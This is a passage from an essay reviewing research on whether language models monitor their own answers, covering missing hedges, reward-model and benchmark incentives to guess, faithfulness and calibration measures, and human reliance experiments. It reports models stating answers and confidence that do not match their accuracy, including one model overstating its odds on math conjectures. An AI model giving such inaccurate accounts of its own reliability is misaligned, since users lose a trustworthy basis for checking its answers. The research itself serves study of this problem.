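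The lieutenant did not weigh options, but he clearly noticed that events didn't fit his understanding of the fire, and he acted on it. Experts like him are good evidence that thought doesn't require deliberate reflection, though they don't show that it can do without the simpler kind of monitoring that Proust describes. The lieutenant's case suggests how valuable that monitoring can be.

### Which of the claims survive

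The claim that self-monitoring improves reliability has the best support. Infants who could ask for help made fewer mistakes, and the lieutenant's unease saved his crew. Liu and colleagues also cite research that links metacognition to success at school, though a correlation can't show which causes which. But self-monitoring improves reliability only if the signals people rely on are connected with the truth. On questions that most people get wrong, a person who trusted her confidence would keep wrong answers and withdraw some correct ones.

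The claim about reflective knowledge also holds, because reflective knowledge by definition includes a judgement of one's own beliefs. It lets the critics draw the modest conclusion that something that never monitored its answers could not know how far to trust them, and could not warn anyone else.

The claim that all thought requires metacognition fails in the form that the argument from missing doubt needs. If a thinker had to monitor each thought with another thought, the second thought would need monitoring too, and so on without end. Peirce and Dewey support a requirement of doubt only for deliberate inquiry. Davidson, even if he is right, requires a general understanding of error but no check on particular beliefs. Patients with prefrontal damage still judged dots as well as ever when their ability to judge their own answers had fallen by about half.

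A weaker version remains possible, on which every thinker must have at least some capacity to monitor itself, perhaps only through feelings. The experiments can't refute this, because nobody in them lacked that capacity altogether. But even if the weaker version is true, an answer given without monitoring could still come from thinking, because people who can monitor themselves don't always do so. Someone who remembers a geography lesson well can say "Canberra" at once and know the answer without asking herself how sure she is.

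## Why models' answers seldom express doubt

A person who says without hesitation that Canberra is the capital of Australia usually knows it, but a language model can sound just as sure when it doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

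Anyone who asked three times could tell that the model was unsure, but a single answer gave only a date. The argument from missing doubt starts from the claim that models usually answer like this, without expressing doubt.

### How often models hedge

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. When the prompt contained only the question, just 5% of the answers expressed any degree of confidence, whether with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" or an assurance such as "I'm certain". Asking for a step-by-step explanation raised the share to 16%, and asking the models to indicate their certainty raised it to about 65%. Even with such instructions, most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt.

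The 5% figure is partly due to the format. Multiple-choice questions call for a single letter, and people taking an exam don't write "probably B" either.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which Kalai and his colleagues published in Nature in 2026, contains newer results from SimpleQA, a test where models write their own answers to 4,326 short factual questions. Many of the questions are obscure, such as which years a particular Mexican general was vice president. The figures in the first four rows below are derived from the published scores and may be off by a point or two.

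| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% |

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer, even when they come from the same company. Of two OpenAI models, o4-mini answered almost every question and was usually wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined almost two-thirds of the questions. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of them, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so it had not been declining at random.

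The first premise is therefore too sweeping if it means that models hardly ever admit ignorance. More accurately, they admit it much less often than they are wrong. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which declined to answer a third of the questions, got about 45% of the others wrong. The companies have since released newer models. The test also has no separate grading category for hedged answers, such as those that begin "I would guess".

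*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports a similar split in published results on a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. A few declined often but gave fewer correct answers as a result.

### Doubt in the reasoning trace

Reasoning traces read differently from final answers. Liu and colleagues cite several analyses that found reasoning models often reflect on their own work there. A model may write "wait", reject a step and try another approach.

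When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its trace, checked each letter and reached the right answer, 1. A user who saw only the "1" would not know that the model had checked anything.

The way developers reward models probably explains some of this contrast. If a program checks only the final answer, a model loses nothing by writing "wait" while reasoning, and gains if a second attempt turns out better. Expressing doubt in the final answer doesn't increase the reward in this way.

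Models also express doubt in their reasoning traces, so looking only at final answers underestimates how much they produce. An unhedged answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model wasn't monitoring itself. But a "wait" in the trace doesn't prove that it was, since the word could be a habit of style. Whether such passages correct errors is a separate question.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make final answers more cautious. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues cites studies in which longer reasoning increased the number of false statements and made models worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 makes significantly fewer false statements than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Both findings could be true, since the results probably depend on how a company trained its model and which questions the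 researchers chose.

### Raters who prefer plain statements

Much of the text that models learn from sounds authoritative, so they rarely express doubt even before post-training. Post-training seems to make them even more assertive. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training and found that the earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions trained on human ratings did the opposite.

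To find out why models seldom express doubt, researchers examined collections of ratings in which people had chosen the better of two texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. When a hedged text was paired with a plain statement, raters chose the hedged text 9% less often. They also slightly preferred plain statements to ones that stressed certainty.

These differences are small. People often hedge when they have little to say, so the raters may have rejected some of the texts because they were worse in other ways. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the raters disliked the hedges or the poor answers that contained them.

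A further test came closer to doing so. Developers often use ratings to train a second program, called a reward model, that predicts how much raters would like a text. Zhou and colleagues gave one reward model questions about capital cities, each paired with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. The replies stopped before giving an answer, so answer quality couldn't explain the difference. Post-training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, so even a mild preference among raters could remove most hedges. But the test covered only one reward model, and companies may since have corrected for the bias in theirs.

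### Tests that reward guessing

A second explanation, from Kalai and colleagues, is that the tests companies use to compare models reward guessing. They liken models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure should still write something, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

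p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays only above 75% confidence. At 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so "I don't know" is much the better choice.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
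| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Most tests of language models use the scoring in the first row. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, covering science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a useful answer that contains factual errors.

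Their Nature article also shows how this scoring can discourage an improvement. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system gave no answer. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably prefer the more careful version, yet it would rank lower if only right answers counted. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, GPT-5's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

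These incentives explain why a model might guess, but not why it lacks the knowledge. Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to the first stage of training. A model can learn spelling from the patterns in many examples, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that after this stage a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if the training data contain no errors and include plenty of examples of "I don't know".

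The scoring argument is convincing about what a test-taker should do, but there is less direct evidence of how far it explains what models do. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for these scores when they choose data, methods and models. But OpenAI presumably faced much the same rankings when it released o4-mini, which declined to answer 3% of the time, and GPT-5-mini, which declined 63% of the time. Companies evidently have considerable freedom to make their models more cautious.

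Both explanations weaken the second premise of the argument from missing doubt, that nothing monitors an answer that expresses no doubt. Even a model that always calculated its exact chance of being right would do best under the usual scoring by guessing every time, and raters would still prefer its answers without "probably". Its answers could look the same as those of a model that monitored nothing. The missing hedges in real models' answers are therefore weak evidence that those models don't monitor themselves, though this doesn't show that they do.

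### Matching the words to the uncertainty

If a model is uncertain but its words express no doubt, researchers should be able to measure the mismatch. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* Under their measure, a model expresses its uncertainty faithfully if the doubt in its words matches its internal uncertainty about the same answer.

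They measure each side on a scale from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give a claim, judging only by how the model worded it. To measure confidence, they have the model answer the same question 20 more times and count the share of new answers that do not contradict the original. For a response that makes n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

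where the sum runs over the claims. In the Canberra example, about 16 of 20 new answers would be "Canberra", so the model's confidence is 0.8. If it writes "It's Canberra", its decisiveness is close to 1 and its faithfulness about 0.8. If it writes "It's probably Canberra", and readers take this to mean about 80%, its faithfulness is close to 1.

On this measure, a model that is nearly always confident would score well without ever hedging. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues also calculated a score that gives equal weight to every level of confidence. On this second score, a model that never hedges gets 0.5, however often it is confident.

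Researchers tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of factual questions. When the prompt asked for a short, full answer, none of the models hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers often conflicted. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on how well their hedging matched the consistency of their answers. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best scores were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, both on questions about obscure people and things, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The models now hedged some answers, but they often hedged consistent answers and stated inconsistent ones as fact.

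This is better evidence for the critics than the missing hedges alone. A speaker who leaves out "probably" to please an examiner should be able to put it back in the right places when asked. These models mostly couldn't, which fits the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model's hedges aren't based on any confidence signal. But the models date from 2024 or earlier and might have done better with different instructions or training.

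Later researchers tried both prompting and training. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared ways of prompting models to express their uncertainty faithfully. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that first trains a model to state its confidence as a number. The rewards depend on whether this number matches the model's internal uncertainty and whether the answer is right. A separate step handles the wording, so developers can change the style of the hedges without repeating the training.

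According to Liu and colleagues, leading models still mostly fail to express their uncertainty faithfully, even with many specialised prompts. A prompt telling the model that it has good metacognition brought consistent and significant improvements across a variety of models, as did training that also rewarded accurate self-assessment. The prompt can't have given the models new information about their own answers, so they probably already had some of what they needed.

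In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added hedges to a model's own answers and then trained the model on the results. Their method aims to change how a model words its answers without changing which answers it tends to give. It worked across several models, which suggests that these models had been leaving out doubt they could have expressed.

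A model that hedges might have learned to do so whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without using any information about its own internal state. Yona and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk and recommend experiments to test whether changing the model's internal state changes its hedges.

It also points out that fixed training examples are hard to get right, because the right hedge depends on what a particular model knows at the time. An example that pairs a question with "I don't know" teaches honesty only if the model lacks the answer. Otherwise, it teaches the model to understate what it knows.

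### Why hedging every answer is no cure

Developers could easily make a model add "I may be wrong" to everything it writes. The warning would be true, but it would not help readers decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. This model is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but it has zero discrimination, because its right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

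The measure of faithfulness can reward a model for hedging every answer equally. If a model presented every answer as a coin toss, with a decisiveness of 0.5, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average across all levels of confidence. It would then score 0.75 on the adjusted measure, higher than any model in the 2024 test. A good score is therefore convincing only if the model's hedging also varies with its confidence.

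Declining every doubtful question isn't a good solution either. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it would be more confident in the right one 71% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding the answers it was least sure of, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it were more confident in the right answer 85% of the time, near the top of the range they found in published research, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

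This is why they prefer hedging to declining. A doctor who is unsure of a likely diagnosis can offer it as a possibility, which gives the patient useful information and a reason to have it checked. Some mistakes would remain, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no internal uncertainty to express. Koriat's experiments showed that people, too, tend to be confident in whichever answer they would give again, whether or not it is right.

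Users may not welcome frequent hedges, which would be tiresome in a conversation about a poem or a piece of code. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can apply to a single claim. A model could flag one doubtful date in a long answer and state the rest plainly.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers' guidelines could in principle settle how much doubt a model should express. OpenAI publishes guidelines for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. Kalai and colleagues report that the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

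This ranking conflicts with the usual scoring of tests, which treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. But it doesn't specify how much credit no answer should get. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, no answer could score 0.01 or 0.99 without changing the order. At 0.01, a model should guess unless its answer is almost certainly wrong, while at 0.99 it should decline unless its answer is almost certainly right. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague for this reason and suggest stating a test's penalties in the questions themselves.

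How serious an error is also depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. If the user doesn't mention what the answer is for, the model has to judge how cautious to be.

### What missing doubt does to readers

Readers tend to interpret a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer. They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time both when the opening expressed certainty and when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

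The participants had almost nothing except the wording to judge by, so the wording probably affected them more than it would in everyday use. Still, the result suggests that if a model is trained to leave out hedges, its answers will sound confident to people even when they contain no explicit claim of certainty.

False confidence can also have lasting effects. In another version of the experiment, people saw complete answers and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. When the system always expressed certainty about right answers and doubt about wrong ones, they made the right choice 97% of the time. For a different group, the system expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. This group made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, although the system's wording was accurate by then. A group that saw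 the opposite mistake, doubt about right answers, recovered almost completely, to 98%.

Steyvers and Peters expect the problem to be worst for people who know little about a subject, because they find it harder to judge whether someone else is an expert. Citing 2025 research by Steyvers and others, they say these users may be swayed by superficial features of an answer, such as its length or lack of hedges. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a gap between what models know and what users believe the models know, and argue that faithful expressions of confidence are crucial to closing it.

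AI advice can also affect whether people admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Two of the three researchers are among the critics who say that language models lack metacognition entirely. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

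In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could choose whether to see the model's answer. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically. Some groups earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
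| 1b | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI's advice must have led people to answer some questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

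The risk of losing money made people more careful in experiment 3. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without that risk, and gave more correct answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail. Someone who has often had good answers from AI systems has some reason to trust the next one, particularly on a trivial question such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. No one has yet tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

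The experiments also didn't compare plain advice with hedged advice, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the missing doubt. Some of it may have come from having any answer on the screen. A follow-up experiment could give some participants the same wrong answers, starting with "I'm not sure, but". If they reacted like the people in Zhou's experiment, who usually chose to look the answer up when it was hedged, many more would decline to answer.

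## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

When a user asks how sure they are of an answer, most models will give a number, such as 90%, even if the answer itself expressed no doubt. If these numbers were accurate, users could use them to decide which answers to check. They would also be evidence of self-monitoring, because a model with no information about its own reliability could give its right answers higher numbers only by luck.

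### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Model A states 60% confidence every time, so it has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Model B states 90% on the six right answers and 70% on the four wrong ones, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones but is badly calibrated.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

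ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A's answers are all in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its error is 0. B's fall into two bins:

(6/10) × |1.0 − 0.9| + (4/10) × |0 − 0.7| = 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often you would win, counting a tie as half a win. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. You would win all 24 with B, so its AUROC is 1.0. Every pair is a tie with A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level expected by chance.

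| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 0.34 | 1.0 |

B looks more like a system that can assess its own knowledge, because its confidence depends on the particular answer. Anyone who had seen A's score on a similar test could have supplied its 60% without reading the questions. B's error is also easy to correct, since a user who noticed that 90% means right and 70% means wrong would know which answers to check. Adjusting A's numbers couldn't provide that information. Still, B's numbers don't prove that it monitors itself, because the four questions it got wrong may have looked hard to everybody.

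Both measures have weaknesses. The calibration error depends on how researchers choose the bins. Putting all of B's answers into one bin, with average confidence of 82% and accuracy of 60%, would reduce its error from 0.34 to 0.22. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and A scores 0.24 while B scores about 0.20. B therefore does better despite its worse calibration, so a good Brier score does not prove good calibration.

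AUROC depends partly on skill. Someone who is better at a task usually finds it easier to tell her right answers from her wrong ones, even if she is no better than others at judging herself. Psychologists allow for this with the ratio meta-d′/d′. In a task such as detecting a faint light, d′ measures skill:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A person's skill at detecting lights is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of lights she detects, F is the share of blank trials on which she reports a light, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Meta-d′ is the level of skill at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as hers does. Liu and colleagues describe the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ as a measure of metacognitive efficiency. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, and her confidence reflects much less of the available information than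 her answers do. The patients with prefrontal damage had a ratio of 0.46 when they judged dots. Research on language models more often reports AUROC, which doesn't adjust for accuracy, so comparisons between a strong model and a weak one need some care.

### Early results and the effect of post-training

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In one of their methods, a model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was true. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true". The results were encouraging, and larger models did better.

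The confidence figures that models wrote in their answers were much less accurate at first. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found average calibration errors above 0.377 for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an open model. A model that was always 90% sure and right just over half the time would have an error of about that size. GPT-4 had a lower error and a higher AUROC. The researchers suspected that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence.

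Post-training can make calibration worse. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, that models have well-calibrated uncertainty after the first stage of training and lose some of it afterwards. That report compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options before and after post-training. The loss makes sense because the first stage rewards probabilities that match how often similar texts continue in each way, while post-training pushes probability towards the single reply that scores best.

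Stated confidence doesn't have to get worse in the same way. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with output probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The stated numbers were often slightly better calibrated. How the models produce those numbers internally is a separate question.

### People and models on the same questions

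In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies. Three of these concerned the participants' own performance. In the first, they guessed what quick sketches showed. In the second, they answered trivia questions that were hard to look up, and in the third, they answered questions about an unnamed university whose data were not online.

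Each task began with a short practice round in which participants learned the correct answers. They then estimated how many questions they would get right in the main round. After the main round, they estimated how many they had got right, without seeing their scores. Each cell in the table gives the average estimates before and after the main round and, in brackets, the number they got right.

| Participant | Sketches (20) | General trivia (22) | University trivia (30) |
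|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1, then 12.9 (12.4) | 11.2, then 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0, then 16.7 (15.5) |
| ChatGPT | 13.2, then 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1, then 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7, then 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini | 10.0, then 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8, then 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8, then 20.2 (16.7) |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1, then 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9, then 20.3 (19.3) |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8, then 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0, then 17.5 (14.1) |

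Gemini identified fewer than one in twenty of the sketches, yet its estimate of its score rose from 10 before the task to more than 14 afterwards. People's estimates became clearly more accurate after the sketches and never became significantly less accurate. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates usually became less accurate. Sonnet's improved in one task and got worse in the other, and only Haiku's improved in both.

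Cash and colleagues think that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as how hard it was to recall an answer, and that models have no such experience. The results for ChatGPT and Gemini fit this explanation, but those for Haiku don't. The models could also have made the second estimate more simply, by adding up the confidence ratings they had already given for each answer. If a model's estimate doesn't fit those ratings, it has failed to use information about itself that was already in the text.

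On individual answers, models' confidence separated right from wrong about as well as people's did. Cash and colleagues compared the two 28 times using AUROC, which measures this separation. The models did better in 10 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in 4. Some of these ties mean little, because neither people nor models could do the task. On trivia questions such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in 2024, people's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, and the models' ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. The sketches are a better test, since a player can see how well a guess fits the drawing. On those, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76.

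People did better in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025). They got 66% of yes-or-no questions right with an average confidence of 70%, so they were only slightly overconfident, and much less so than any model with similar accuracy. On nearly 35% of the questions, they gave their answer a 50% chance of being right. The researchers suggest that a person may see that a question is about a Roman emperor and realise she knows little Roman history.

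Across eleven models and six sets of questions, Michael and colleagues found that average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard sets and were underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have seen in people since the 1970s.

To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also had to state the probability that the guess would be within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. The models' average confidence rose less than it should have as the range widened. It went from 34.2% for guesses within one year to 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, while the correct probability went from 9.6% to 92.0%.

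Any noisy estimate tends to show this pattern. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will stay too high when questions get harder and too low when they get easier. People and models can therefore both show the pattern even if different mechanisms produce it. Confidence tracked the true probability much more closely in models that write a reasoning trace, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for ordinary chat models.

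### Calibration in recent models

The best models can now match a careful person on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, which would score about 0.19. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent small model, at 0.367.

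Some of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been in the right place, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. High-performing models usually gave 25% confidence on these, the correct figure for a blind guess among four options, though their guesses were right slightly more often than that. These models can evidently report doubt when asked. But a model only has to understand such a question to recognise that it can't answer it, so these results are weak evidence of whether it can detect a mistake in an answer it might have known.

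Stated confidence matches accuracy less well on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before GPT-6, had 123 answers in the top confidence bin on one set of questions. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. Nearly every answer was in that bin, so a user could hardly use the model's stated confidence to decide which ones to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

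Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than an open model with 32 billion parameters, but had about twice the calibration error, 0.248 against 0.125. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), where models had to fill gaps in proofs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 0.13. At the highest confidence level, however, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, while Gemini 3.1's was 0.12, so someone who wanted to accept only the most confident answers would be much safer with GPT-5.2.

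In the most severe test, a model had to predict its own success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (a branch of mathematics) that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each one a probability and then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false answer, which left 87.

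| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the problems, but it solved 9. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. It often found a promising way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler problem and treated this as nearly a proof.

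The way the researchers chose the problems probably exaggerated the model's overconfidence. The model attempted only conjectures it was optimistic about, and choosing problems this way selects many where the optimism was mistaken. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

The model's stated confidence still distinguished somewhat between problems it solved and problems it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. It was about three times as likely to solve problems to which it gave at least 75% as the rest, so it would make sense for a mathematician with limited computing time to start with those. The AUROC is very uncertain, though, because there were only nine successes. A rough calculation puts its 95% range at about 0.5 to 0.9.

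### The discrimination gap

An AUROC of about 0.7 is typical. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. These results include some from methods that don't use stated confidence. One such method, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

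These figures are too low for a model that has to avoid mistakes by withholding answers. The simulated model described earlier had an AUROC of 0.71, and it had to discard 52% of its valid answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. If the 5% is a share of all questions, the model would at first get 75 out of 100 questions right and 25 wrong. With the stricter rule, it would give about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about one in eight of its answers would still be wrong. It would not answer the other 59 questions, although it had the right answer to 39 of them.

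Yona and colleagues call this shortfall the discrimination gap. They estimate that a model would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 to lose fewer than 5% of its valid answers, and they found no method that reaches this on questions that depend on knowledge. They conjecture that models may never be able to separate their errors from their knowledge perfectly. In their view, recent models make fewer factual mistakes mainly because they encode more facts, not because they have become better at detecting gaps in their knowledge.

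Two kinds of evidence have been cited for the conjecture that models have no internal record of their factual errors. Models sometimes give wrong answers with high internal confidence, so that confidence does not distinguish these answers from right ones. And when researchers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, the models did not learn to confess to factual errors. They may have had no record of those errors to report, but the training may also have been too narrow, so the conjecture remains open.

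Part of the gap may come from what researchers ask models to rate. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate each response from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task had taken, and the model's ability to do it. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. On average, each model's best scale had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points above that of its confidence rating. Picking the best of seven scales after the fact exaggerates the benefit, but effort was the best scale too often for chance to be a likely explanation. Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best on recall.

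The models therefore had information about their likely failures that their confidence ratings did not reflect. That information may have been about the questions rather than about the models themselves. A long calculation looks laborious to anyone who reads the question, so a model could rate its effort from the question alone.

People have a discrimination gap too. In the studies by Cash and colleagues, human participants' AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 depending on the task. An AUROC of 0.75 seriously limits a system as a source of medical advice, but it is no reason to deny that the system thinks.

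### What models learn when they practise

Weather forecasters became well calibrated through practice with feedback. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, gave ten fairly small open models similar practice. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without a reasoning trace. For each question, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave to the correct option. They then trained the model to predict this probability before answering, and tested it on question categories left out of the training.

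Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. Afterwards it was 0.73, and every model improved. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the untrained models wrote out their confidence as a number, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from their activations.

The more interesting result concerns what the trained models were predicting. It could have been accuracy, which was what the training rewarded, or it could have been consistency, meaning how strongly the model favours one option over the others:

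consistency = 1 − H / log M

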